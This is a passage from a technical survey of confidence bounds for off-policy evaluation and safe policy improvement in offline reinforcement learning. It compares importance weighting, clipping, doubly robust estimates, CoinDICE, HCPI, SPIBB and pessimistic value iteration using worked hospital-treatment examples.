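Long horizons make the method impractical. Suppose that doctors choose between two treatments ten times during a patient's stay, that they made each logged choice by a fair coin flip, and that the target policy always prescribes one treatment in each situation. The ratio is 2 at every step where the log agrees with the target policy and 0 at every other step. A trajectory that agrees all ten times has a weight of 2^10, or 1,024, and all other trajectories have a weight of 0. The range term of the empirical Bernstein bound, which does not depend on the observed spread, is proportional to the largest possible weight. At δ = 0.05, reducing this term to 0.1 takes about 88,000 trajectories. With five choices it would take about 2,800, and with twenty about 90 million.

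The variance term is even larger. If every patient treated according to the target policy avoids complications, the weighted returns have a variance of 1,023, and the variance term is still 0.29 with 88,000 trajectories. The hospital would get a lower bound of about 0.61 for a policy under which no patient has complications, because only about 86 of the 88,000 patients received the treatment that the target policy would have chosen at every one of the ten steps.

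An analyst can easily avoid part of this waste by weighting each reward only by the ratios up to its own step, because a reward at step three cannot depend on what doctors do at step seven. This helps when rewards arrive along the way, but not when the only outcome is the patient's condition at discharge.

### Clipping the largest weights

*High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) introduced a lower bound that limits the range of the weighted returns by clipping them, which means replacing any return above a threshold c with c. Clipping cannot raise the average return, so a lower bound on the clipped average is also a lower bound on the policy's value.

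The bound relies on returns being non-negative, so that all the clipped numbers lie between 0 and c and the range term grows with c instead of with the largest weight. If returns could be negative, a large weight could produce a large negative number, which clipping from above would leave unchanged. Clipping the weight itself, another common practice, would be worse because it would shrink that negative number towards zero and raise the average, so the result might no longer be a lower bound. Rescaling every return to lie between 0 and 1 beforehand avoids both problems. A hospital that records harm as 1 should put a lower bound on the rate of good outcomes instead, because clipping the harm records would lower its estimate of harm.

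Clipping lowers the estimate more when more of the policy's value comes from trajectories with very large weights. Suppose the behaviour policy chose treatment A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, while the target policy chooses each half the time. A trajectory of ten B's has a weight of 2.5^10, about 9,500, but the target policy would produce it for only one patient in 1,024. Clipping at 149, the weight of a trajectory with seven B's and three A's, lowers the average by at most 0.043. It also reduces the number of trajectories needed for a range term of 0.1 from about 821,000 to about 12,800. In the fair-coin example, by contrast, every non-zero weight is 1,024, so clipping at 149 would discard 85% of the policy's value.

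The threshold c must be chosen using different records from those used to compute the bound, because a search over thresholds on the same records would tend to pick one that gives a high bound by chance. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses 5% of the data to choose c and the rest to compute the bound.

### Dividing by the sum of the weights

A weighted average can fall outside the possible range of returns. If the coin had given the new drug to 430 of the 1,000 patients and all of them had done well, the estimated success rate would be 430 × 2.5 / 1,000, or 107.5%. Self-normalised weighting divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n, so an uneven split between the two drugs no longer distorts the estimate, which is 100% in this example.

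Dividing by the sum of the weights biases the estimate. With a single record the weight cancels, and the estimate is that patient's return, whichever policy the hospital is evaluating. Hanna, Stone and Niekum explain in *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) that the estimate leans towards the old policy's value in small samples and moves towards the new policy's value as records accumulate. If the old policy is better than the new one, the lower bound may therefore be too high. They consider this harmless when the only question is whether the new policy beats the old one, because an estimate pulled up towards the old policy's value is still below it.

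The shared denominator also makes the terms of the average depend on one another, so the usual inequalities do not apply. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, derive a lower bound for problems with a single decision per case. For any x of at least 2, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−x),

value ≥ B · (self-normalised estimate − ε) − √( x / (2n) )

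where any negative quantity counts as 0. The factor B, at most 1, corrects for the bias and equals 1 when the two policies are the same. The term ε allows for chance in the logged actions, and one can compute it by repeatedly simulating new actions from the known behaviour policy for the same cases. The last term allows for chance in which cases appeared. The theorem requires that each case have exactly one right action, with a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for all others. That suits classification tasks, but the drug trial would not qualify, since a patient might do well on either drug.

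The effective sample size summarizes how badly two policies match. It is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is 400 for the drug trial's 1,000 patients and about 86 for the 88,000 coin-flip trajectories. In a synthetic test by Kuzborskij and colleagues, 10,000 records had an effective sample size of 655. Their lower bound and three other finite-sample bounds stayed below the true value in all 100 repetitions. None was tight, though theirs was considerably tighter than the others for δ up to 0.1.

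A simpler bound based on Chebyshev's inequality was vacuous on seven of eight real datasets. On two of the eight, every interval was vacuous at δ = 0.01, so Kuzborskij and colleagues raised δ, the error probability, to 0.05 to get usable results. That is reasonable when comparing methods, but if δ were chosen after seeing the results in a certificate, the stated error probability would no longer hold.

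### Weighting a model's errors

A doubly robust estimate combines the weights with a model that predicts returns. For a single decision, each record contributes

prediction for the target policy + w · (observed return − prediction for the logged action)

The estimate is right on average if either the weights or the model is correct, provided that the model is fitted to separate data. Correct weights make the weighted errors cancel any bias in the model. If the model is correct, its errors average zero whatever the weights are.

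If a model predicts a 95% success rate on the new drug for every patient, the variance of the contributions in the drug trial falls from 1.47 with plain weighting to 0.12. With 1,000 patients and δ = 0.05, the empirical Bernstein lower limit on the success rate rises from 0.82 to just under 0.90. But the largest and smallest possible contributions are still 2.5 apart, as with plain weighting, because the full weight still multiplies an error that can differ by 1 between a good and a bad outcome. Over ten steps, that distance can again reach the order of 1,000, so a strict bound improves little. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which extended these estimates to sequences of decisions, notes that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice and that researchers use normal approximations instead.

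### Intervals built from value functions

The ratios are multiplied together because the method uses the probability of a whole trajectory. *CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) instead gives each logged step its own weight, which is how often the target policy would reach that situation and take that action, divided by how often the pair occurs in the data. The policy's value is the weighted average of the rewards over single steps. A long hospital stay then contributes many separate weights rather than a product that doubles at every step.

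These ratios, which underlie Jiang and Xie's measure of data coverage, can't be calculated directly, so Dai and colleagues infer them from a balance condition. The target policy's visits to any situation must equal the visits that start there plus those that arrive from other situations, with later visits counting for less. To get an interval, they consider every reweighting of the n logged steps within a statistical distance of ξ/n from equal weights. Each reweighting gives a value for the policy, and the interval runs from the lowest to the highest. For a 95% interval, ξ is 3.84. The method does not need the behaviour policy's probabilities, so it can be used when nobody recorded how likely each treatment was.

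In exchange, it assumes that the recorded situation contains everything relevant to what happens next. If a patient's response also depends on unrecorded history, the balance condition can give the wrong weights. Chandak and colleagues note that without this assumption, the variance may unavoidably grow with the horizon. The functions in the calculation must also be able to represent the policy's true value function, which gives the expected later return from each situation and action. If they cannot, the computed value can be off by up to twice the largest error of the best available approximation, however many records there are.

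The 95% figure holds only as the number of records grows without limit. A second theorem covers finite samples, but at the same confidence it requires a ξ of about 99, even before adding terms for the flexibility of the functions. That value alone makes the interval roughly five times as wide as the large-sample one. Dai and colleagues call the finite-sample version conservative and tested only the large-sample version. In 200 repetitions each on a two-action problem and two small simulated worlds, the proportion of intervals that contained the true value was close to the requested level, and the intervals were narrower than those from weighted trajectories.

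On a simulated robot arm with 25 trajectories, the intervals contained the "true value" less often than requested. That value was the median of many neural networks trained on logged data, so the test could not detect an error that all the networks shared.

*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) presents a related method with a finite-sample bound. A correct value function satisfies the Bellman equation, in which the value now equals the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. The method keeps every candidate function whose violations of this equation on the data are small enough to be due to chance, then takes the lowest and highest policy values among them as its bounds. It needs no importance weights, but like the lower bound that Jiang and Xie describe, it is valid only if the candidates include the true value function, which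 the data alone cannot establish.

### One part of the data proposes and the other tests

So far, the target policy was chosen without using the logged data. If the hospital instead searches the log for a good policy and reports the highest bound it finds, the probability that this bound exceeds the policy's true value grows with the number of policies it tries. With two candidates, that probability can double. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, Saito and Nomura (2024) found large overestimates after searches over many candidates.

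*High Confidence Policy Improvement* prevents this by splitting the log. The algorithm uses one fifth of the trajectories to search for a single candidate, favouring policies that look good and seem likely to pass the later test. It uses the other four fifths to test that candidate once. The user sets a minimum value beforehand, such as the current policy's estimated performance. If the candidate's lower limit reaches that minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate, and otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". A policy whose true value is below the minimum can pass through chance variation in the test data, but the probability of this is at most δ. "No Solution Found" means only that the algorithm could not certify this one candidate from these records, so a better policy may still exist.

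With few trajectories, the search tends to pick a candidate that looks excellent on the fifth of the data it uses and then fails the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore also try a version that searches only among mixtures of a new policy and the initial one. Staying close to the initial policy also keeps the weights small. In the fair-coin example, a half-and-half mixture takes the preferred treatment with probability 0.75, which lowers the largest ten-step weight from 1,024 to about 58. The range term then falls to 0.1 after about 5,000 trajectories.

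The 2015 experiments, run with δ = 0.05, covered a small grid world, the standard Mountain Car problem (a car with a weak engine must rock its way up a hill), and online ad targeting with data from a Fortune 20 company. On Mountain Car, the clipped bound never certified a change with 50 trajectories but did with 900, or with 400 when the search used mixtures. An approximate bootstrap bound found improvements with as few as 50. With 5,000, all the bounds led to an optimal policy.

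No bad policy passed the safety test in the grid-world or advertising trials, and one passed in fewer than 0.6% of the Mountain Car trials. These rates come from a version that runs the procedure repeatedly, collecting new data with each improved policy and reusing earlier test data. The rates are encouraging, but the proof does not cover them because the reuse means the candidate policy is no longer independent of the test data. Even with fresh test data, the chance of having passed a bad policy grows with each round. The original paper put the chance of at least one bad policy in k rounds at no more than 2δ, but *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ. At δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 1 after twenty rounds and no longer guarantees anything.

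### Exact and approximate intervals

In this field, an interval is called exact if its error probability is at most δ at every sample size. An approximate interval's error probability approaches δ only as the sample grows. Student's t-test gives an approximate interval because it treats the average of the weighted returns as normally distributed. The bootstrap, which is also approximate, draws n trajectories from the log with replacement, recomputes the estimate, repeats this perhaps 2,000 times, and takes the 5th percentile of the results as a 95% lower limit.

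The argument for approximate bounds is that exact ones waste data. Thomas and colleagues computed 95% lower limits on the mean of a skewed distribution in 100,000 trials at each of several sample sizes. The clipped bound was never wrong, although a 95% limit is allowed to be wrong in 5% of trials. The t-test had an error rate below 5% in small samples, rising toward 5% in larger ones, while a bootstrap that corrects for skew stayed near 5% throughout. Thomas and colleagues note that analysts of medical research already rely on this bootstrap, and argue that if the environment changes over time, assuming that the sample mean is normally distributed may be a minor error compared with assuming that the future resembles the past.

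That last argument is a weak defence of a certificate because the two errors can add up. The test distribution was also mild, with a skewness (a measure of lopsidedness) of 1.4, compared with about 32 for the ten-step weights from the fair coin.

With weights that extreme, it matters whether the hospital wants a lower bound on the success rate or an upper bound on the complication rate. Suppose it has 500 of the ten-step trajectories. There is a 61% chance that none of them agrees with the target policy at every step. All the weighted returns are then 0, and both the t-test and the bootstrap give an interval from 0 to 0. A lower bound of 0 on the success rate is valid, though useless, but an upper bound of 0 on the complication rate could lead the hospital to approve a policy that harms every patient.

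Other measured failures are milder. Hanna and colleagues' bootstrap bounds roughly kept to the allowed 5% error rate on two simulated tasks, but every method could exceed it with only two trajectories. In tests by Kuzborskij and colleagues, an interval based on empirical likelihood, a relative of *CoinDICE* for single decisions, was very close to the true value on average. But its lower limit varied so much between samples that, for small δ, it exceeded the true value more often than δ allowed.

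Bootstrapping also measures only the variation between samples, so it cannot reveal a bias that all of them share. One of Hanna and colleagues' methods fits a model of the environment to each resampled log and simulates the target policy in it. When they deliberately used a type of model that could not represent the true dynamics, the bound converged to the wrong value as they added data. It was too low, which is safe, but a different model could make it too high. They derive a limit on this bias, but it is so loose that subtracting it would lose most of the gain. They recommend exact methods where safety must be strictly guaranteed and there is enough data. Where the behaviour policy is unknown, as in records of doctors' unexplained choices, they think the model-based bootstrap may be the only option.

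A policy with a good average return can also, on rare occasions, have disastrous results. Chandak and colleagues weight the records to bound the whole distribution of returns, which gives simultaneous bounds on the mean, any percentile and the average of the worst cases. They offer exact bounds with a guarantee and bootstrap bounds that are often much tighter but have no guarantee.

### Measured widths on simulators and hospital records

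*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tries to narrow the intervals with simulated data. Its method, DR-PPI, fits a generative model to half of the log and uses it to simulate trajectories under the target policy. The average simulated return is a first estimate, and the importance-weighted returns in the other half correct its bias. The two halves then swap roles, and the method averages the two results. The interval uses a normal approximation, so its guarantee holds only for large samples.

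The table gives the widths of 95% intervals from *PERRY*, for DR-PPI and for two methods that use only the real log.

| Setting | True value | Weighted returns with bootstrap | Doubly robust | DR-PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory simulator | −428.51 | 1,982 | 2,744 | 1,918 |
| Sepsis simulator | −0.56 | 1.48 | 1.23 | 1.19 |
| HalfCheetah (simulated robot) | 1,975.75 | 272 | 5.5 × 10³¹ | 282 |
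| MIMIC-IV (hospital records) | 0.746 | 1.09 | 7.6 × 10²¹ | 1.19 |

The hospital records cover patients given potassium through a drip, and the reward is 1 if their potassium level is in the normal range soon afterwards and 0 otherwise. The intervals from bootstrapped weighting and DR-PPI are both wider than the reward's entire range. Only the lower end matters for a decision to deploy, and it is 0.56 for the bootstrap and 0.29 for DR-PPI. A hospital that required a value of at least 0.70 would have to abstain under either method, although the measured value was 0.746. The very wide doubly robust intervals come from a learned value function that was badly wrong in those two settings.

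Simulated data did not help much there. DR-PPI narrowed the intervals only where the environment was random and the generative model was good, as in the inventory and sepsis simulators. Adding simulated trajectories to the log without correcting for their bias gave far narrower intervals that were wrong. On the hospital records, one such interval ran from 0.711 to 0.719 and missed the measured value.

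That measured value is itself open to question. Mandyam and colleagues measured it in patients who received higher doses but computed the intervals from patients who received lower doses. The two groups may differ in how ill they were, and the low-dose records may contain few examples of the higher doses.

In repeated runs, DR-PPI intervals contained the true value 96% of the time in the three simulators and 98% on the hospital records. Each rate comes from 50 runs, except the HalfCheetah rate, which comes from 25. By the exact binomial calculation, 2 misses in 50 runs are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 12%, so 50 runs are too few to confirm that the rate is 5%. The method also sometimes needs to clip weights, and the theory does not account for the bias this introduces. In the inventory and sepsis simulators the policy's value is negative, so clipping would tend to raise the estimate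 and could make the lower limit too high.

*PERRY* also includes a conformal method that gives an interval for a new policy's value from a patient's particular starting condition. For one starting condition in the hospital records, the interval was only 0.13 wide. The method pools patients with similar but not identical conditions, so its guarantee allows for some loss of coverage. Measured coverage ranged from 92% to 98%.

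All the weighted methods depend on knowing the behaviour policy, and Mandyam and colleagues measured how errors in it affect interval coverage. In the inventory simulator, the true behaviour policy chose each of 11 actions with probability 0.091. They raised five of these probabilities and lowered five others by the same amount before computing the weights. A shift of 0.01 reduced DR-PPI's coverage from 96% to 90%, and a shift of 0.03 reduced it to 72%. For the hospital records, they had to estimate both policies from the data. A hospital that expects to evaluate new policies later can avoid errors from estimating the behaviour policy by recording the probability of each treatment when it makes the choice.

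## Pessimistic value estimates as certificates

Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of a policy chosen beforehand. Pessimistic value iteration, which Jin and colleagues analysed in 2020, uses the log to choose a policy and produces a lower bound on that policy's value in the same calculation. Like *CoinDICE*, it doesn't need the behaviour policy's probabilities.

### Choosing by the lower limit

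Suppose 1,000 of the hospital's patients received antibiotic A and 60% recovered within a week, while 10 patients received antibiotic B and 80% recovered. A rule that chooses the drug with the highest average recovery rate picks B, but the averages for rarely used drugs are the most likely to be far from the true rates. A drug with a true recovery rate of 50% has a 5.5% chance of producing at least 8 recoveries in 10 patients. If the hospital has tried ten such drugs on ten patients each, there is a 43% chance that at least one of them matches or beats B's 80%. Jin and colleagues call this effect spurious correlation, because the policy and the errors in the estimates depend on the same data.

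The pessimistic rule subtracts a penalty from each drug's average before comparing the two. With δ = 0.05 split evenly between the drugs, the one-sided Hoeffding margin is 0.043 for A and 0.43 for B. The lower limits are about 0.56 and 0.37, so the rule picks A, and A's certificate is 0.56. The hospital can report the higher limit without a separate test set because both limits hold at once with probability at least 95%. The exact binomial limits, 0.57 and 0.44, lead to the same choice. B may still be the better drug, but ten patients are too few to justify giving it to everyone.

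When treatment involves several decisions, the calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. For each situation and action, it estimates the immediate reward plus the average pessimistic value of the situations that follow, which it has already computed. It then subtracts the penalty for that situation and action and raises any negative result to zero. In each situation, it picks the action with the highest result, which becomes the situation's pessimistic value, and then moves back one step.

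### Two bounds from the same penalty

T(s, a) is the true expected reward of action a in situation s plus the true average of the next step's pessimistic values. The log gives an estimate of T(s, a), and Γ(s, a) is the penalty. The penalty is valid if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within Γ(s, a) of T(s, a) for all situations, actions and steps at once.

If the penalty is valid, the estimate minus Γ is at most T(s, a). After the last step, the pessimistic value and the learned policy's true value are both zero. Now suppose that the pessimistic values at some step are no higher than the learned policy's true values. One step earlier, T(s, a) is then no higher than the true value of taking action a and following the learned policy afterwards, so the penalised estimate isn't either. Repeating the argument back to the first step gives

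pessimistic value at the start ≤ true value of the learned policy

Raising negative results to zero keeps the lower bound valid when rewards cannot be negative. The hospital can compute the left side because it contains only counts, averages and penalties.

The second bound uses the other side of the error. The estimate is at least T − Γ, so after subtracting the penalty it is at least T − 2Γ. The learned policy picks the action with the highest penalised estimate, which is at least as high as the estimate for the optimal action. Each step therefore adds at most 2Γ, evaluated at the optimal action, to the gap between the optimal value and the pessimistic value. Adding up the steps gives the theorem of Jin and colleagues:

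optimal value − learned policy's value ≤ 2 × average total penalty along the optimal policy's trajectories

As with the two painkillers, the hospital cannot evaluate the right side, because it does not know which policy is best.

The proof also bounds the gap between the optimal value and the certificate. The certificate is therefore tight when the log contains many examples of what the optimal policy would do, even if it contains few of anything else. This gives the hospital reason to expect a useful certificate from a log of competent decisions, but it still has to compute the certificate to see whether it is useful.

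### How penalties add up

Now suppose that doctors make ten decisions about each patient, each time choosing between two treatments, and that the hospital sorts patients into 50 conditions. The return is 1 if the patient leaves without complications and 0 otherwise. This gives 1,000 combinations of step, condition and treatment, and each needs its own penalty and its own share of δ.

With 1,000 records of each combination, the Hoeffding penalty is 0.070. The calculation subtracts it at every step, for a total of 0.70, so a policy with a true success rate of 95% would get a certificate of about 0.25. With 10,000 records of each combination, the total penalty is 0.22 and the certificate is about 0.73, which is still below the 0.90 the hospital requires.

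A Bernstein-style penalty uses the observed variance instead. If 95% of patients do well, the final outcome has a variance of 0.0475, which is divided among the ten steps. If each step contributes equally, the empirical Bernstein penalties add up to 0.35 with 1,000 records of each combination and 0.056 with 10,000. With 10,000 records, the certificate is about 0.89. To compute these penalties, the hospital needs only the counts, the largest possible return and the observed variance.

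These calculations use a separate part of the log for each step. Otherwise the pessimistic values at the next step would depend on the same records as the current estimate, and the usual inequalities would not apply directly. *Learning Upper Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* (2025) also splits its data this way. If a combination appears at most once in its part of the log, the method sets the penalty to the largest return still possible, so the estimate has no effect.

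Splitting the log into ten parts with 10,000 records of each combination of condition and treatment requires 10 million patients, if all conditions and treatments are equally common. Importance weighting would reach a similar margin with about 2.6 million, for a policy chosen beforehand. With twenty decisions, however, importance weighting would need about 2.7 billion patients and the pessimistic calculation about 43 million, because the weights double with every decision while the penalties are only added together.

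A pessimistic calculation can also reject a well-supported action. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) describes an action that leads to a "forest" of rarely visited situations with good outcomes. For example, 1,000 patients might receive an operation and end up in 500 different conditions, with two patients in each. The average of the 1,000 outcomes is a good estimate of how patients fare after the operation under existing care. But two records are too few to estimate the value of any one condition, so the calculation subtracts nearly all of the estimated value at the next step and rejects the operation.

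*Selective Uncertainty Propagation in Offline RL* (Krishnamurthy, Gangwani and colleagues, 2023) addresses a related source of excess caution. It builds a confidence interval for the effect of departing from the behaviour policy at a single step, and carries back uncertainty from later steps only to the extent that the action changes which situations follow. For example, if a search engine's recommendation doesn't affect what a shopper searches for next, uncertainty about the later search has no bearing on that recommendation. In the hospital, treatment usually affects the patient's next condition, so the interval would have to include more of the later uncertainty.

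### Faster rates when one action is clearly best

Learning can be much easier than these penalties suggest when the best action is clearly better than the others. Suppose two drugs have true success rates of 0.60 and 0.50, and the hospital has records of 738 patients on each. With probability at least 95%, the first drug's average in the records is above 0.55 and the second's is below 0.55. If the hospital picks the drug with the higher average, it then picks the better drug and its shortfall is zero, although its estimate of that drug's success rate is still uncertain.

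*On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Nguyen-Tang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for sequential decisions. Suppose that in every situation the optimal action is better than any suboptimal action by at least some fixed value Δ > 0, and that the data cover what the optimal policy does. Then the shortfall in value between the algorithm's policy and the optimal one shrinks at a rate of about 1/K, where K is the number of trajectories, rather than the usual 1/√K. Under further conditions, including a unique optimal action in each situation, the shortfall is exactly zero once K passes a finite threshold.

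The algorithm adapts to the gap without taking its size as an input. It does require information about which actions the behaviour policy could have taken, so that it can avoid the rest. Evaluating the bound, however, requires both the gap's size, Δ, and a measure of how well the data cover the optimal policy. The zero-error result also requires the threshold. All three quantities depend on the optimal policy, which is unknown.

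Even with those quantities, the faster rate might not help at realistic sample sizes. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two bounds are

d³H⁵κ³ / (Δ · K) and H²d^(3/2)κ / √K

where d is the number of features describing a situation and action, H is the number of steps, and κ measures how poorly the data cover the optimal policy. With d = 10, H = 10, κ = 2 and Δ = 0.1, the first bound is lower only when K exceeds 1.6 trillion. Actual learning can be far quicker. In simulations by Nguyen-Tang and colleagues with at most 1,000 trajectories, the shortfall already fell faster than 1/√K.

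In the two-drug example, the hospital could confirm its choice from its data if the first drug's lower limit exceeded the second drug's upper limit. Confirming the choice takes more patients than picking the right drug, because the hospital has to show that the first drug is better.

### Certifying an improvement on current practice

A hospital already has a treatment policy, and it may only need to know that a new one is no worse. This is the aim of safe policy improvement, which requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

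value of the new policy ≥ value of the behaviour policy − ζ

The slack ζ (zeta) is the largest loss that the guarantee allows. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that because of this slack, a "safe improvement" may not be an improvement. A policy can also improve on current practice without meeting the risk limit. For example, if 15% of patients have complications now, a policy that lowers the rate to 13% still fails a limit of 10%.

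*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduced a method called SPIBB, which counts how often each pair of situation and action appears in the log. For pairs with fewer than a chosen number m of records, the new policy copies the behaviour policy's probabilities. In each situation, it gives the remaining probability to whichever action looks best among those with at least m records. If doctors chose a treatment 5% of the time in some situation and the log has fewer than m records of that choice, the new policy also chooses it 5% of the time, however good or bad the recorded outcomes were.

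Their theorem gives the slack as

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) · √( (2/m) · ln(2 · S · A · 2^S / δ) ) − estimated improvement

where V is the largest possible return, S and A are the numbers of situations and actions, and γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to one now. The estimated improvement is the new policy's advantage in a model fitted to the log. If it is larger than the first term, ζ is negative and the theorem certifies a real improvement.

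Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a grid of 25 squares with four actions, where reaching the goal earns 1 and the discount factor is 0.95. The behaviour policy has a value of 0.4 and the optimal policy 0.6. They repeated the experiment 100,000 times with new data and measured the average over all runs and over the worst 1%. With m = 20, SPIBB was safe in these worst runs and still came close to the optimum on large datasets. But with the same m and δ = 0.05, the first term of the formula is 128, which makes the certificate vacuous because no return in this task can exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 33 million records of every state-action pair that the policy is allowed to change.

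The other methods in the comparison had similar problems. Two relied on a safety test that failed every time, so anyone following it would never have deployed their policies. The importance-weighted method of Thomas and colleagues performed best with an error probability of 0.9, which makes its guarantee almost meaningless. One pessimistic method learned a policy that stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of pursuing the goal. Planning without protection sometimes produced disastrous policies even from large datasets, because the behaviour policy took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice.

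A variant of SPIBB can give a rarely recorded action less probability than the behaviour policy did, but never more. The proof of safe improvement no longer applies with this change, yet the variant was usually safer and better than the original in these experiments. That advantage depended partly on the behaviour policy favouring good actions. When the data came from a random policy, the original did slightly better.

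Later work has made the threshold easier to compute. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) describes a binary search that finds the m required for a chosen ζ and δ. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* still calls the amount of data needed for each pair substantial.

Decision Points RL, the method of Sharma and colleagues, changes fewer decisions. It recommends an action in a given situation only if the action appears there at least m times in the data and its estimated value is at least the behaviour policy's. If no action qualifies, it defers to the doctor. It plans only over the situations where some action qualifies, called decision points, and treats everything between two of them as a single long step. Unlike SPIBB, it does not need the behaviour policy's probabilities during training, which is useful because doctors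 usually cannot say how likely they are to choose each action. In a grid-world test, SPIBB's worst-case results got worse when it had to estimate those probabilities.

The guarantee for a finite number of situations is

new value − behaviour value ≥ −(V / (1 − γ)) · √( (1/m) · ln(C/δ) )

where C is the number of pairs with at least m records. Rarely visited situations don't count, however many there are. If 30 of the 100 pairs in the SPIBB grid passed the threshold of 20, the possible loss would be 11.3. That is much lower than 128 but still vacuous. To bring it down to 0.1 would take about 256,000 records per pair instead of 33 million. The right side is never positive, so the theorem can limit the harm from a change but cannot certify a benefit.

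Sharma and colleagues also applied the method to intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. Because these patients' measurements are continuous, the method counts similar patients within a fixed distance, and the guarantee is weaker by a further 3ε, where ε is the largest difference in value between neighbours. Nobody knows ε, so a user has to assume an upper limit. With m = 50, the method deferred to the doctors more than 95% of the time, so a clinician could review its few recommendations one by one. It was the only method tested with a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions, but this is an off-policy estimate and doesn't show that patients would do better.

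*SNPL* (2025) uses a stricter rule for problems with several goals. It first narrows a set of candidate policies, then computes lower limits on their improvements, corrected for that selection. It returns a new policy only if the limit for every required goal is above zero, which certifies an improvement on each of them. Otherwise, it keeps the current policy.

### Certificates that change with each patient

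The policy certificates of Dann and colleagues bound how far the current policy's value is from that of the best possible policy. To compute a certificate, their algorithm takes an optimistic value, an upper bound on what any policy could achieve, and subtracts a pessimistic value for the policy it is about to use. In a version that uses background information about each patient, the certificate can be small for a common type of patient and large for an unusual one, so a doctor knows when to step in.

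This works because the algorithm keeps collecting data. It picks the actions with the highest optimistic values, so an action that looks promising only because it is poorly known gets tried, and its upper bound comes down. With a fixed log, no new data arrives to lower the bound. For the antibiotics, B's upper limit is 1 and A's lower limit, allowing for errors in both directions, is 0.55. The certified shortfall is therefore 0.45, and it will stay there until somebody treats more patients with B. A hospital with a minimum acceptable recovery rate should compare that rate with A's lower limit of 0.56 instead, since it doesn't have to prove that A is the best drug.

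Dann and colleagues give penalties with explicit constants that hold for all episodes at once, so the certificates can be computed while learning continues. The certificates are wide, though. With 50 situations, two actions, ten steps and δ = 0.05, the pessimistic calculation still applies a penalty of 0.59 times the largest remaining return to an action tried 10,000 times. Much of this penalty comes from a factor of 2√S, included because the policy being evaluated depends on the same data.

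### What the penalty takes for granted

All of these certificates depend on a valid penalty, and its validity rests on assumptions that the hospital can test only in part.

When there are too many situations to count separately, the method has to fit a function to the data, and the penalty is valid only if the function has the right form. Suppose 1,000 patients received a dose of 1 and 60% recovered, and another 1,000 received a dose of 2 and 80% recovered. A straight line through these results predicts that everyone recovers at a dose of 3. If the relationship is linear, the margin for this prediction at δ = 0.05 is 0.087, so the certificate is 0.91 for a dose that nobody has received. If a dose of 3 is toxic, the certificate is false, and more records at doses 1 and 2 would shrink the margin without correcting the error.

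For linear models, Steier recommends fitting value functions to part of the data, measuring how badly they violate the Bellman equation on the rest, and checking whether the violations grow with the number of steps. If they do, the model has the wrong form. Passing is weaker evidence that the form is right. The straight line fits both recorded doses perfectly, so data held back at those doses can't be used to check the line at a dose of 3. A proof in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) relies on the same difficulty. It uses problems that differ only in the rewards of actions missing from the log, so their datasets are identically distributed and no test on the data can tell them apart.

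Planning backwards also requires the result of each intermediate calculation, as well as the true values, to fit the model. This condition on the intermediate results is known as completeness. *Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability* (2026) notes that the usual calculation can violate completeness even if every policy's value is linear. It proposes an algorithm that adds up the recorded rewards up to a stopping point and uses a carefully chosen value for what follows. Steier observes that completeness can rarely be checked in practice.

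The constants cause a more mundane problem. For linear models, Jin and colleagues set the penalty to

c · d · H · √(ln(2dHK/δ)) · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

where φ is the list of d features for a situation and action, and the last factor measures how little the data say about that combination of features. If every pair has its own feature, this factor is roughly one over the square root of the pair's count. The theorem guarantees that some constant c works but doesn't give its value. In a small example, *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2022) found that the method's performance was highly sensitive to c. A user can tune c for good performance, but the proof no longer applies unless the chosen value is at least as large as the one it requires.

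A data-splitting version of the theorem does have explicit constants. With ten evenly represented features, ten steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and 10,000 trajectories, the penalty is about 12 at each step. The largest possible return is 10, so the certificate is zero.

The trajectories need not always be independent. Jin and colleagues allow doctors to change their treatment choices as they learn from earlier patients. However, the proof requires that the outcome and the patient's next condition depend only on the recorded condition and treatment. A hospital can look for some violations, for instance by checking whether a patient's earlier history helps to predict the next condition, but it cannot detect a doctor's unrecorded impression that a patient was too frail for the new drug. Assigning treatments at random, with probabilities that depend only on the record, would prevent bias from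 such impressions.

### Recent bounds with computed values

Much new work on pessimism still proves rates. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends pessimistic value iteration from the average return to other measures, including the average of the worst outcomes, which is often what a safety decision is about. But its bounds on the shortfall depend on how well the data cover the unknown optimal policy, and they grow with the emphasis on bad outcomes. The constant that captures this emphasis is 1 for the ordinary average and 20 for the average of the worst 5%.

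Two projects from 2025 compute numerical certificates for neural-network policies, using PAC-Bayes bounds. These apply to a policy drawn at random from a distribution over policies. The user fixes one distribution, the prior, before seeing the test data and may choose another, the posterior, afterwards. The further the posterior moves from the prior, the looser the bound. For losses between 0 and 1, a standard version is

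kl(observed loss, true loss) ≤ ( KL(posterior, prior) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

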